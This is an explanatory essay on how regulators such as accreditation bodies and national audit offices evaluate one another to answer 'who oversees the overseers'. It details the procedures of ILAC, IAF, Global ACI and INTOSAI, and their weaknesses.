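# Mutual peer evaluation among regulators as an answer to the question of who oversees the overseers

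## The oversight regress and three ways to end it

In mutual peer evaluation, bodies that oversee others also examine one another, with no higher body above them. Accreditation bodies work this way. Each country usually has one, which attests the competence of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Staff from other countries' accreditation bodies examine it in turn. National audit offices, which audit a state's accounts and programmes, do something similar when they invite colleagues from abroad to review their work. Both practices answer the old question of who checks the checkers. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, now face the same question, since no international inspector oversees them either.

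A peer evaluation is a structured examination of one body by staff of similar bodies against stated requirements. Audit offices call their voluntary form of it "peer review". A circle of peers is a set of overseers that evaluate one another, with no higher body evaluating any of them.

### The regress as an argument

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. The economist Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, drew out the difficulty: guards of a second level need guards as well, and nobody has an infinite supply. This is the oversight regress, the problem that each overseer seems to need a further overseer, without end. Written out as an argument, it rests on three premises:

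1. An overseer deserves trust only if another trustworthy body oversees it.
2. A body that oversees an overseer is itself an overseer.
3. No body oversees itself, either directly or by way of the bodies it oversees.

Any trustworthy overseer A must have a trustworthy body B overseeing it. B is an overseer too, so a trustworthy C must oversee B. C cannot be A, because A would then oversee itself through B. C must therefore be a new body, as must its own overseer D, and the series never ends.

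An endless series is not absurd in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. The claim that every natural number has a successor is uncontroversial. The claim that every event has an earlier cause is harder to accept, because physics gives good reason to think that past time is finite. An endless series is therefore a problem when something outside the argument limits how many members it can have. The number of overseers is limited because states have finite budgets and staff. If the premises hold, the series must stop somewhere, and every overseer below that point loses its claim to trust.

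The regress can end in three ways, each with a counterpart in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask what supports a belief if every reason needs a further reason.

- **Stop at a final authority.** A court, a minister or an electorate has the last word and needs no overseer of its own, which means giving up premise 1 for at least one body. Foundationalism is the matching view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and carry all the rest.
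- **Continue without end.** All the premises stand, and there is always one more overseer. Infinitism is the matching view that every reason needs a further reason and that none may appear twice.
- **Close the chain into a circle.** The overseers oversee one another, and premise 3 goes. Coherentism is the matching view that beliefs can support one another, in a loop or as a whole system.

Each way of ending the regress has a standing objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* reports the usual complaints that foundations are arbitrary (why should the questions stop here?) and that circles beg the question. Infinitism remains a minority view among philosophers, and no government could set up an endless chain of overseers. The most a government can do is add another level of control after each scandal, which postpones the question. That leaves institutions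 with a final authority, a circle, or some mixture of the two.

An analogy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against endless chains also helps show how serious the objection to circles is. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. Anne's sugar has an origin if someone along the line owned a bag, but not if the line of borrowers never ends. If Devi has to borrow from Anne, the line becomes a circle in which Devi and Anne are waiting for the same bag, and nobody has any sugar.

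Peer evaluation may do more than pass trust along. If it did only that, trust among peers would have the same problem. The encyclopedia uses the philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive explanations, in which one thing has a property because the next thing has it, and non-transmissive ones, in which the next thing also has the property but explains the first in some other way. Applied to oversight, the distinction weakens premise 1. An evaluator who sees an assessor overlook a faulty calibration has learned something, even if nobody has evaluated the evaluator. Her own standing matters mainly to outsiders who cannot judge her work. A circle of peers can therefore hold some trust of its own, and how much depends on what the evaluators find out first-hand and what they accept on other members' word.

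### From a toy to the peers of an accreditation body

A painted toy sold in the United States falls under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whose *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* lists children's toys among the products that need an outside test. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the manufacturer generally must not own, manage or control the testing laboratory. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify only if the Commission finds, by a specific order, that the laboratory's safeguards against pressure are good enough.

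An accreditation body vouches for the laboratory that tests the toy. In October 2025, for example, the International Accreditation Service (IAS, 2025) accredited Consumer Testing Laboratories (Far East) to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. The seven-page certificate lists the individual tests it covers, including total lead in surface coatings. Accreditation is deliberately narrow. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines it as formal recognition that a laboratory meets competence requirements "to perform specific tasks", so a laboratory accredited to measure lead may not be accredited to test for anything else. Assessors also examine the laboratory's management to see whether commercial or financial pressure could distort its results.

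The American rule ends the regress with a circle, in which accreditation bodies vouch for one another. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations and last checked this one in February 2026, the accreditation body must be a signatory of a recognition arrangement, whose members accept one another's accreditations as equivalent. To join, an accreditation body must pass a peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. According to ANAB's *International Recognition*, peer assessments attest that this American accreditation body meets the standard, and it has signed the arrangements of two regional groups, one for the Americas and one for Asia and the Pacific.

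Up to this point, each examiner was a different kind of organisation from the one it examined. A laboratory tests a toy, and an accreditation body assesses the laboratory. Accreditation bodies, however, are assessed by other accreditation bodies rather than by a higher authority.

A US regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, names three levels of activity. Conformity compares a product with a standard, accreditation evaluates the laboratory or certifier, and recognition evaluates the accreditation body. The government keeps final authority in reserve, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, can take on recognition itself. It leaves the ordinary work to others and steps in only when US law directs it to, when another agency asks, or when an industry has to satisfy a mandatory foreign requirement and no suitable alternative exists.

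The toy's chain combines direct government authority with reliance on the arrangement. The Commission decides for itself whether to accept each laboratory, and it can suspend or withdraw that acceptance. Under the rule, however, an accreditation body counts as competent because it has signed the arrangement.

Many unsafe toys can remain on the market even when the chain of overseers is well ordered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which applies the Union's accreditation rules to toys, states in its preamble that many unsafe toys are still sold there. This is weak evidence against accreditation, because the preamble does not distinguish toys that an accredited laboratory passed from toys that no such laboratory tested.

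### ILAC, IAF and Global ACI

The American rule names an arrangement that belonged to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). According to *IAF and ILAC merge to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2025), by Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, ILAC had brought accreditation bodies together since 1977 for their work on laboratories, inspection bodies and related services. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) had done the same since 1993 for their work on certifiers, the firms that attest to things like a company's quality management. ENAC found no technical reason for having two organisations. In almost every country, the same accreditation body did both kinds of work and had to belong to both organisations.

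ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* dates the decision in principle to merge with IAF to a joint assembly in Frankfurt in 2019, and the new organisation's legal registration, in New Zealand, to December 2024. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both on 1 January 2026. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) explains that ILAC and IAF remain only as legal entities, until their trademarks no longer need protection, and asks regulators to replace the old names in their rules over time. Until they do, a reference such as the one in the American toy rule may stay in force, although the organisation it names has stopped operating.

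In the same letter Global ACI describes itself as "the international authority on the accreditation of laboratories" and of other bodies, but its structure suggests that it is not a final overseer above the accreditation bodies. It is their own organisation, and the people who run it come largely from the bodies under evaluation. The members elected a chair from the Gulf states' accreditation body and a vice-chair from Italy's. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, staff of the British body took part in the committee responsible for the new arrangement. Global ACI (2026) told the press that this arrangement is an agreement between accreditation bodies to recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) reports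 that regional associations of accreditation bodies continue to support the evaluations and undergo peer evaluation themselves.

Individual laboratories and certifiers cannot join directly, so they cannot vote as members on the bodies that assess them. The separation is incomplete, however, because stakeholder organisations can join.

Governments also help decide which bodies may join, so mutual evaluation is less closed than it first appears. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, attended the Prague meetings of April 2026 only as an observer. It had declared its intention to join, but European accreditation bodies first wanted changes to the statutes, and the final decision lay with the federal economics ministry (DAkkS, 2026).

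### From a ministry's accounts to its auditor's peers

Public spending has a shorter chain of oversight. A transport ministry pays for a road and keeps the accounts. The national audit office checks whether the payments were lawful and the accounts correct, and often whether the road was worth the money. The office's value depends on its independence from the government, so the government is a poor choice to oversee it. A second audit office above the first would need its own auditor. Some audit offices therefore ask their counterparts in other countries for a peer review.

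These offices meet in the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which calls a national audit office a "supreme audit institution". According to the National Audit Office of Estonia, representatives of 34 such offices founded it in Cuba in 1953. Its members are now the audit offices of 194 states, the European Court of Auditors and five associates. INTOSAI (2022) calls itself an umbrella organisation for external government audit. It is non-governmental and has held consultative status with the United Nations since 1998. Its motto, in English, is "mutual experience benefits all", which suits a body for exchanging knowledge better than a tribunal.

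The two circles differ in what a member stands to lose by staying out of peer evaluation. A laboratory's lead test may have to satisfy a regulator on the other side of the world, so the body that accredited the laboratory needs foreign colleagues to accept its work. If it avoids evaluation, it risks its place in the arrangement. An audit office writes mainly for its own parliament and public, and its reports count at home whether or not a foreign audit office has looked at its methods. If it never invites its peers, it may lose only advice and some reputation.

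### Willingness, detection and consequence

Hurwicz imagined three guards in a ring, each watching another. In his account, the ring succeeds only if watching actually brings about truthful behaviour. This condition is broad. Suppose a laboratory reports too little lead because its method fails to dissolve one kind of paint. The accreditation body's assessors missed the fault, and now a team of peers is examining how the accreditation body works.

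Whether a reviewer wants to report honestly depends on her incentives, and better training in chemistry would not change them. She may notice that the assessors never questioned the method but leave this out of the report because her own accreditation body will also be evaluated, perhaps by someone the report would embarrass. Or she may include it because a lax report would damage her if the fault came to light later.

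An honest review team may still miss a defect. If its members all learned to check the same records in the same way, and their own laboratories at home use the same method, they have a shared blind spot, a defect they all miss for the same reason. Stronger incentives to be frank would not help, because the reviewers have found nothing to report. A joint test, in which several laboratories measure the same painted sample and compare results, might reveal the defect, but only if at least one of them uses a method that dissolves the paint. From a clean report alone, an outsider cannot tell whether the accreditation body was competent, the reviewers kept quiet about a defect, or they all missed it.

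An evaluation team may describe a defect in full, and the accreditation body may still change nothing. Its peers can then refuse to accept its accreditations, but this matters only to the extent that someone outside the group relies on their acceptance. According to DAkkS, the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a state's law or a private contract refers to it. Where neither does, an accreditation body that fails its evaluation loses some standing among its peers, but the laboratory can go on selling its lead tests.

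## How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

In a peer evaluation, colleagues from abroad read an accreditation body's files, question its staff and observe its assessors at work in laboratories. Other members of the recognition arrangement then decide whether the body may join or stay. IAF and ILAC's *IAF/ILAC Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2025), known as A2, sets out the common rules.

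The evaluators judge whether an accreditation body can tell a competent laboratory from an incompetent one; they do not test toys or measure lead themselves. They apply ISO/IEC 17011, which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation, as well as the mandatory documents of the international organisations.

Regional groups organise most of this work, and ANAB notes that accreditation bodies typically seek global recognition through their own region. A2 sets the minimum, and each group adds its own procedures. The February 2026 procedures of APAC (2026), the group for Asia and the Pacific, are stricter than A2 in some places and more detailed in many. They also change quickly. APAC's *MRA series* lists version 1.34, dated May 2026, three months after version 1.32.

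### Two editions of the rules

IAF and ILAC published the current edition of A2 on 10 September 2025, and it becomes mandatory on 10 March 2027. According to Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), its members agreed in Bangkok in October 2025 to keep the June 2023 edition valid until that date, unless Global ACI adopts its own document first. An evaluation in late 2026 may therefore still follow the older edition.

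The new edition mainly changes how groups plan evaluations. IAF (2025) lists a risk-based approach, more flexibility for regional groups, and the use of technical experts in new specialised fields. APAC included risk-based planning in its February procedures, ahead of the deadline.

### Preparing the visit

Under the 2025 edition, a body applies in writing and names the fields in which it wants recognition. It must have carried out only one accreditation procedure in each field, whatever the result. APAC, by contrast, requires three years of full operation and at least two accredited organisations in each field. Full operation means that the body has taken a client from application to re-accreditation with its own staff. The difference matters because evaluators cannot tell from a single file whether a body notices when a laboratory's work gets worse after accreditation.

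A management committee, a small group of members that runs the arrangement day to day, considers the application and appoints the evaluation team. The applicant learns the team members' names and may object to them. It also writes a self-assessment on the template in *IAF/ILAC A3* (2023), which is mandatory for every peer evaluation against the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011. A common template makes reports from different regions easier to compare, but because every team uses the same headings, all of them are more likely to overlook a problem that fits under none.

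The documents must reach the team three months before the visit. If they reveal large gaps, the committee can arrange a preliminary visit, which in APAC usually takes two or three days. The full visit then cannot take place until the body has acted on the preliminary team's findings.

The 2025 edition also lists warning signs that the group must consider when planning. They include a sudden rise or fall in the number of accreditations, high staff turnover, too few technical staff for the number of accredited organisations, a formal complaint under investigation, and a history of weak corrections. Any of these can justify a larger team, a longer visit or more observation.

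By default, the team has one evaluator for each combination of activity and standard, so a body that does many kinds of work needs a large team. UKAS, the British accreditation body, reports that more than ten evaluators from several countries spend at least a week on site every four years.

Under APAC's procedures, the evaluated body pays for the team's travel, hotels and meals but not for the evaluators' time, so an evaluator's employer does not lose a paying client when the evaluator reports a fault. The employer does give up the evaluator's working time, and A2 requires every accreditation body to contribute its fair share of staff.

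### Watching the assessors at work

The visit should preferably fit within a seven-day week. After a private briefing and an opening meeting with the accreditation body's managers, the team splits up. Some evaluators study records at the office, while others go out with its assessors to observe them assessing a laboratory, inspector or certifier, which accreditation bodies call "witnessing".

At the lead-testing laboratory from the toy example, an analyst would prepare a paint sample while an assessor watched her, and a foreign evaluator would watch the assessor. The evaluator would judge whether the assessor checked the right things, and would care whether the lead result was correct mainly as a sign of how well the assessor works.

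According to IAF and ILAC, the evaluation team should normally witness an assessment in every main field at each regular evaluation. A main field corresponds to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. A regional group may leave some fields out after analysing the risks, but the team must still witness at least half of the main fields at every re-evaluation and all of them within two consecutive evaluations. Since evaluations are four years apart, about eight years could pass between two observations of the same field.

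APAC does not use this flexibility. In each evaluation, its teams witness at least one assessment in every main field and sample only among narrower sub-fields. Even so, they may see only one assessment in a field where the body has accredited many laboratories. The team leader can ask to witness more, and APAC lists the number and geographical spread of accreditations among the reasons to do so.

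The check is narrower for certifiers, because evaluators should watch only the part of the assessment that takes place in the certifier's office. They do not go along when the accreditation body's assessors observe a certifier's auditors inside a client's factory, although a careless auditor would be easiest to spot there.

File reviews fill some of these gaps. The team reads a representative sample of files for every main field and checks how the accreditation body chose its assessors and whether their expertise matched the work. In the earlier example of the laboratory whose method fails to dissolve one kind of paint, the file would show the mismatch if the body had sent an assessor without any training in chemistry. But if it had sent a qualified chemist who trusted the same method, the team would find nothing wrong in the file.

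### From findings to a vote

Before leaving, the team presents its findings to the body's managers. APAC calls a finding a "nonconformity" if the body fails to meet a requirement and a "comment" if it meets the requirement but could do better. The body must identify the cause of each nonconformity, establish how far the problem extends and correct it. For instance, if its assessors missed a faulty calibration at one laboratory, it must find out whether they missed the same fault elsewhere.

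APAC normally allows one month for this work, and the team leader can extend the period to three. The body may correct factual errors in the draft report. If it still disagrees with the team about a finding, both sides set out their opinions in the report.

An independent review group then checks the report and how the team carried out the evaluation. At APAC, this group is a panel of at least two people, none of whom may come from the team leader's own accreditation body. The panel writes a summary for the members who will decide.

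In APAC, the members' delegates vote in a 30-day ballot. Under IAF and ILAC's rules, the deciding group can approve a body with or without conditions, postpone approval until it has evidence of corrections, or require an applicant to be evaluated again. It can also suspend or expel an existing member. The process should take no more than six months from the first evaluation activity to the decision. The next full evaluation begins about four years after the last one, or sooner if the body changes significantly.

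The result of the vote reveals little about how strict the evaluation was, because a weak applicant is more likely to be delayed by corrections than to lose a vote. A2 notes that an applicant should rarely need a new evaluation, because a report normally reaches the vote only after the team and the committee agree that the applicant meets every requirement. APAC's members may not approve a body until it has resolved every nonconformity.

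If APAC's review panel expects that a report will not lead to a clear consensus among the members, the panel's moderator discusses the problem with the team leader and arranges for a revised report. The revision can fix a badly argued recommendation, but it can also remove a disagreement before the members can vote on it.

### Keeping evaluators at a distance

Several rules limit personal ties between evaluators and the body they examine. Under IAF and ILAC's A2, nobody who has worked for the body or advised it within the previous three years may join the team. Evaluators should come from as many accreditation bodies as possible, preferably with no more than two from any one economy. APAC also excludes evaluators whose employer has advised the body in the last three years, even if they took no part in the work.

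When a body is re-evaluated, a majority of the team must be new, so a team of ten can include at most four people from the previous full evaluation. The returning members can check whether an old fault has recurred, and the new members are less likely to defend the earlier verdict. The team also receives the previous report, so it does not have to rely on the returning members' memories. The same person should not lead two consecutive full evaluations of the same body.

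A large team with members from many countries makes a private bargain difficult, because a lenient evaluator has to persuade her colleagues, and then the review group, to accept a weak finding. Even so, the distance between evaluators and the bodies they evaluate is limited, because accreditation is a small profession and evaluators attend regular meetings or workshops to make their judgements more consistent. Someone who has not worked for a body in three years may still know its managers well.

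Neither the evaluators nor the staff of the evaluated body take part in the decision. In a ballot under APAC's procedures, the evaluated body must abstain. Evaluators may not cast their own accreditation body's vote, but another delegate can cast it.

Before a group carries out a decision to suspend or expel a body, it must tell the body that it can appeal. In APAC, recognition normally continues until the appeal is over. This protects the body from a mistaken or hostile decision, but if the decision was right, foreign regulators keep relying on the body's accreditations during the appeal.

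### What the evaluated body can influence

The career path for evaluators gives some power to the bodies they examine. IAF and ILAC set out three promotions, each of which depends on positive feedback from the evaluated body as well as from more senior colleagues:

- A trainee can become a team member after at least one evaluation.
- A team member can become a deputy team leader after at least two more.
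- A deputy can become a team leader after at least one evaluation in that role.

Someone who wants to lead teams therefore needs the approval of the bodies she examined in at least four evaluations. This feedback is useful because the people being evaluated are well placed to notice when an evaluator came unprepared or misunderstood them. But they may also mark her down for a correct but unwelcome finding.

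The management committee offers some protection, because it makes its own assessment before each promotion and has to look into the reasons for negative feedback. A2 also requires team members to be able to stand by a conclusion based on evidence "despite pressure to change", but the promotion rules add to that pressure. A committee could reduce it by asking evaluated bodies only about team members' conduct and preparation, and leaving the review group to judge the quality of the findings.

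The evaluation team chooses which assessments to witness from a list supplied by the accreditation body. A body that wanted to look good could leave its weakest assessors off the list, or send its best ones once it knew which visits the evaluators would attend. The team leader sets the criteria for the list, and teams should avoid watching the same laboratory or assessors in successive evaluations. APAC also requires a list of the assessments scheduled from at least six weeks before the visit, which makes omissions easier to notice.

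Unannounced witnessing would be hard to arrange, because the evaluators come from abroad and the laboratory has to agree to their presence. Old files are harder to stage because they record ordinary work from before the team arrived, but evaluators need to be able to choose which ones to sample. If the files show much weaker work than the assessments the team watched, the body may have staged those assessments.

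Evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot follow the process. An accreditation body may ask the management committee to release its report to particular interested parties, but must give a reason. If the committee agrees, the body receives the complete report for release, with its own responses and the decision, so it cannot share only the favorable parts. Recipients must also keep the contents confidential. A regulator who wants to read a report therefore has to persuade the evaluated body to request its release.

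Confidentiality may make staff more open about their mistakes, and the reports contain information about laboratories that did not agree to publicity. A redacted summary would protect those laboratories too. Without one, nobody outside the arrangement can compare how strict different evaluation teams are or tell whether the same fault recurs.

A2 contains no explicit rule against two accreditation bodies evaluating each other in turn. Under APAC's rules, if a team leader from one body has recently evaluated another, the committee should avoid choosing a team leader from the second body to evaluate the first. This rule covers only team leaders, and it refers to "a relatively short period" without giving a number of years. Return visits therefore remain possible, and the prospect of one might make evaluators lenient.

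Small groups find it hardest to avoid such exchanges. A regional group can apply for global recognition with as few as three full signatories. Each signatory then has only two possible evaluators within the group, so return visits are unavoidable unless evaluators come from other regions.

### Regional groups evaluate one another too

A whole region could become lenient without any of its members objecting. IAF and ILAC therefore added a second level of evaluation, in which people from other regions examine the regional group. Their *IAF/ILAC Multi-Lateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2023), known as A1, sets out the rules.

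A team of at least two people examines how the group manages its evaluations and reaches its decisions. Before a group's first recognition, the team spends about three days at its secretariat, observes at least three evaluations of accreditation bodies and attends at least one decision. Re-evaluations take place at least every four years, and for these the team spends about two days at the secretariat and observes at least two evaluations. The team leader must already have led three evaluations of accreditation bodies and taken part in two decisions.

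If the observed evaluation includes a visit to the lead laboratory, a regional evaluator may watch the peer evaluator, who watches the assessor, who watches the analyst. Each observer can catch mistakes made by the person they are watching, but is further removed from the testing of the paint sample. The regional evaluator can confirm that everyone followed the procedure without knowing whether the laboratory's method works.

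The sample at this level is small. According to ILAC's *Second General Assembly of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated marks major progress*, Global ACI had 103 full members in October 2025, an average of about 17 accreditation bodies for each of the six regional groups. Two observed evaluations would be roughly one in nine of an average group's evaluations over four years, and a smaller share in a larger group.

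The regional team also chooses these evaluations in consultation with the group under examination, and the evaluators know they are being observed, so the team may see better work than the group ordinarily does. To limit repetition, A1 advises teams to observe different evaluators and accreditation bodies each time.

A1 excludes all members of the region under review, and everyone directly involved in the evaluation, from the vote, so other regions decide. This separation is stronger than the one within a region, where an evaluator's employer may still vote.

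The appeal procedure is less independent. A regional group can appeal to a panel of two impartial representatives of full members and one evaluator from outside the region. The panel only makes a recommendation. The signatories make the final decision, and in IAF the same group of signatories also made the original one.

Withdrawing recognition from a whole region would remove all its accreditation bodies from the global arrangement, including those that had done nothing wrong, and the global organisations would have to evaluate them again. Suspension is far milder because existing signatories keep their position and only new ones are kept out. A1 also allows the members to withdraw a group's recognition for some types of arrangement only. This is probably a more usable threat than full withdrawal, because it does not punish every member for a failure in one field.

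### Who evaluates Global ACI

The evaluations do not extend above the regional groups. A1 has no procedure for evaluating IAF, ILAC or any successor. The resolutions that Global ACI adopted in Bangkok carried the existing evaluation rules over to the new organisation without adding such a procedure.

Global ACI also adopted the results of the old organisations' evaluations. Accreditation bodies that joined as full members became signatories of its arrangement for the fields listed on the IAF and ILAC websites at the end of 2025. Evaluations already under way continued from the stage they had reached. This spared members a large round of new evaluations, but the new arrangement inherited any errors in the old arrangements.

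IAF's *Introduction*, a page from its report on peer evaluation, states that a certificate with the arrangement's mark is "traceable to the highest authority". In measurement, traceability means that a laboratory can link its scales, through a chain of calibrations, to a national or international standard. A certificate with IAF's mark leads instead to a certifier, then to an accreditation body and its regional group, and finally to an assembly of the accreditation bodies themselves.

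Members can still hold Global ACI to account, as in any association, by electing its chair and vice-chair for three-year terms, approving its budget and voting on its documents. Global ACI also has legal duties because, as ILAC notes, it is an incorporated society under a 2022 New Zealand law. But neither the members' votes nor these duties provide an independent judgement of whether Global ACI recognises the right regional groups.

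Members with obligations elsewhere can also put pressure on Global ACI, as European accreditation bodies did over its constitution. When EA, the European regional group, voted in September 2025 to apply for membership, it asked Global ACI to delete the words "engage in trade" from the constitution and to assure members that they would not have to implement documents that conflict with national or regional law. According to DAkkS, EA proposed the necessary amendments at the Prague meeting in April 2026, and Global ACI scheduled a special vote for 18 June. European accreditation bodies could push for these changes because they answer to EU law as well as to their peers. Their influence over the constitution did not, however, replace an examination of how Global ACI does its work.

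### Suspension and withdrawal

Under IAF and ILAC's A2, a group can suspend or expel an accreditation body if the body fails to deal with findings in time or evaluators discover a critical fault. Well-founded complaints, or changes in the body that the committee considers unacceptable, can also lead to a sanction. The sanction may apply to a single field, so a body could lose recognition for its work on certifiers but keep it for laboratories.

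Suspension lasts up to six months. The group decides the consequences case by case. It may forbid the suspended body to advertise its place in the arrangement or mention the arrangement on new accreditation documents, and it may remove the body's vote on matters concerning the arrangement. The body may also have to inform its clients. During the suspension, it must still supervise the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited.

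Withdrawal is a heavier sanction. The body must stop using the arrangement's marks and tell every organisation it has accredited. To return, it must apply again as a new applicant. APAC also ends the body's membership and normally makes it wait two years before reapplying.

Too little has been published to show how often groups use these powers. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* lists the status of the regional evaluations for 2024. The group for the Americas completed an extension of its recognition in November, and a re-evaluation of the Arab group that began in September was still under way. The remaining entries are dates for evaluations between February 2025 and July 2026, including the first re-evaluation of the southern African group.

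IAF's list does not give the number of evaluations, suspensions or withdrawals of individual accreditation bodies. Only the number of evaluations can be roughly estimated. If each of the 103 full members is evaluated every four years, there are about 26 evaluations a year.

IAF's list also does not name a suspended body, which would let a reader follow one case from the discovery of a fault to its correction. The rules do not require anyone to publish such a case. When a group suspends a body, it changes the list of signatories and notifies all the other signatories. It must explain its reasons to the suspended body, but not to the public. Someone who checks the list at the right time might notice the suspension but would not learn its cause.

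A count of suspensions would also be hard to interpret. APAC can suspend a body for unpaid fees, which is unrelated to its competence, and lift the suspension without another evaluation once it pays. A low count could mean that bodies correct their faults before a sanction is needed, or that their peers prefer not to impose one. To tell which is true, outsiders would need to know how many serious faults the evaluators found, how long the bodies took to correct them, and how often the members gave only conditional approval.

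## How national audit offices review one another

A national audit office has no superior to review it. A minister with the power to inspect the office could punish it for an unwelcome report. INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report Peer Reviews on Independence* (2016) cites the Lima Declaration of 1977, according to which audit offices can work objectively and effectively only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and "protected against outside influence".

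Some outsiders can check part of what an audit office does. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has an external auditor for its own accounts and publishes that auditor's report. The report shows whether GAO keeps its books properly, but not whether it audits other agencies well. A parliament can question the head of an audit office, but it relies on the office because it lacks comparable expertise. Auditors from other countries have that expertise and do not answer to the government whose spending the office examines.

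### The office orders its own review

The common guide to these reviews is INTOSAI's *Peer Review Guidelines* (2019), also known as GUID 1900. INTOSAI first adopted it in 2010 as ISSAI 5600. An eleven-member subcommittee that included the audit offices of the United States, Indonesia and Germany revised the content in 2016, so the guidelines come from offices that carry out reviews and undergo them.

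INTOSAI defines a peer review as "not an audit but an assessment and advice provided voluntarily by peers". An office decides whether to have one, and first settles what it wants from the review. It may want to know whether it follows international standards or to get new ideas about method. It may also hope that a good report will raise its standing with parliament and the public. These aims can conflict. INTOSAI warns that an office expecting confirmation of its good practice may not welcome observations to the contrary, particularly if the report will be public.

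The office then looks for reviewers, sometimes two years in advance. INTOSAI suggests approaching other offices informally at first, so that a refusal causes no embarrassment and the office can ask someone else. The office should consider their experience, their languages and any conflict of interest, such as having once been its donor or paid consultant. It should also consider their structure, since some audit offices are courts, some are led by a board and others by a single auditor general. Reviewers from a similar office will understand its procedures more quickly, but those from a different kind may question habits that similar offices share.

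INTOSAI says two audit offices should not take turns reviewing each other, because this could affect their objectivity or appear to. This advice is plainer than anything in A2, the accreditation bodies' common rules. It is also easier to follow, since an audit office can look for reviewers anywhere in the world.

The reviewed office and the reviewing offices set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding, which covers the questions, criteria, timetable, costs and confidentiality rules. The memorandum can also limit the reviewers' access to information. INTOSAI does not forbid such limits, but it asks both sides to consider beforehand whether they would defeat the purpose of the review.

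### What the reviewers examine

During fieldwork, the team reads documents, interviews staff and outsiders, and may run surveys or observe meetings. INTOSAI tells reviewers not to treat the office as a body under audit. For example, if the office had audited the transport ministry's new road, its auditors would have traced payments back to contracts and invoices. The foreign reviewers would normally only follow that audit through the office's procedures to understand how the office plans, supervises and approves its work.

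The standard of evidence is also lower. Reviewers need not formally corroborate what they hear in interviews, whereas few audit offices would accept a ministry's account of its own spending without corroboration. INTOSAI does consider it good practice for the interviewer and interviewee to sign the notes, especially if an interview is the only source for an observation.

In exchange, reviewers may ask broader questions than a compliance check allows, such as what the office is trying to achieve, which alternatives it considered and whether it is doing the right things.

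A review does not normally assess the quality of individual audits or vouch for their conclusions. If an audit office found that a road was worth its cost, the reviewers might confirm that the office has sound rules for hiring traffic experts and checking their work, but they would not judge whether the road was worth the money. If the agreed scope includes audit files, the reviewers examine a sample of them.

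### Who may publish, and who follows up

The team gives its draft to the reviewed office for comment, and the two sides usually meet to agree on the text. INTOSAI wants recommendations to be "persuasive rather than prescriptive". The office can add a written response explaining why it rejects some recommendations.

INTOSAI considers it good practice to publish the review report, but the reviewed office decides whether to do so. The office also decides what to do with the recommendations, because the conclusions are not binding. INTOSAI encourages offices to report their progress publicly, for example in an annual report, and to consider inviting the review team back after one to three years to see what has changed.

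An office that receives a bad report can keep it private, so a long run of favourable public reports is weak evidence that audit offices in general do good work. The partners can partly remedy this by agreeing in the memorandum, before anyone knows what the report will contain, that it will be published.

### A common scale

Reviews with different scopes are hard to compare. INTOSAI's *Supreme Audit Institutions Performance Measurement Framework* (2025) offers a more uniform method, with 25 indicators that assessors score from 0 to 4. The indicators fall into six groups: independence and legal framework; internal governance and ethics; audit quality and reporting; finances, assets and information technology; staff and training; and communication. Three of the indicators apply only to offices with judicial functions.

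The assessors do not calculate a total score, because the indicators are not equally important and their weight varies between offices. Instead, they write a narrative report supported by the indicator scores, and they do not recommend reforms. INTOSAI suggests repeating the assessment every three to five years, which lets an office see whether it has improved on the same measures.

An office can use the framework for a peer review, but it may also assess itself, hire outside experts or mix these approaches. A score of 3 could therefore come from the office's own staff or from foreign auditors. To make scores more reliable, INTOSAI strongly recommends that an independent reviewer check whether the assessors applied the method correctly and had enough evidence. As with GUID 1900, using the framework is voluntary and the head of the office decides whether to publish.

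### The United States: six favourable reviews

Reviews are generally voluntary, but INTOSAI names the United States and Indonesia as exceptions. GAO's audits must follow the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book, which GAO itself issues and which require an external peer review.

GAO's *External Peer Review*, the part of the Yellow Book on the duty to undergo peer review, lets each audit organisation choose its reviewers. The reviewers must give a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. The organisation must publish the report, but it may keep a separate letter with detailed findings private. These rules allow less discretion than INTOSAI does, since GAO could not hide a failing rating.

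The duty is looser in other respects, because some requirements, including a review at least every three years and a written response to a poor rating, apply only to organisations outside certain recognised associations. INTOSAI is one of those associations, and GUID 1900 contains neither requirement. The older Yellow Book rule cited in GAO's *2013 Peer Review Results Final Report* did require GAO to be reviewed every three years. According to GAO's *Peer Review*, the reviews covered 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016, and the next was the review of 2022.

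Nine auditors from Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden carried out that latest review, with Norway in the lead. They visited GAO twice, for two weeks each time, and attended one of the meetings where its managers decide which audits to accept. They also interviewed staff of the congressional committees that oversee GAO. GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023) contains their report.

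The team reviewed the files of three financial audits and 24 performance audits, which assess whether a programme works well. For three of the performance audits, it also examined the evidence behind the key findings. This was a closer look at individual audits than is normal under INTOSAI's guideline, although the aim was still to judge GAO's system of quality control.

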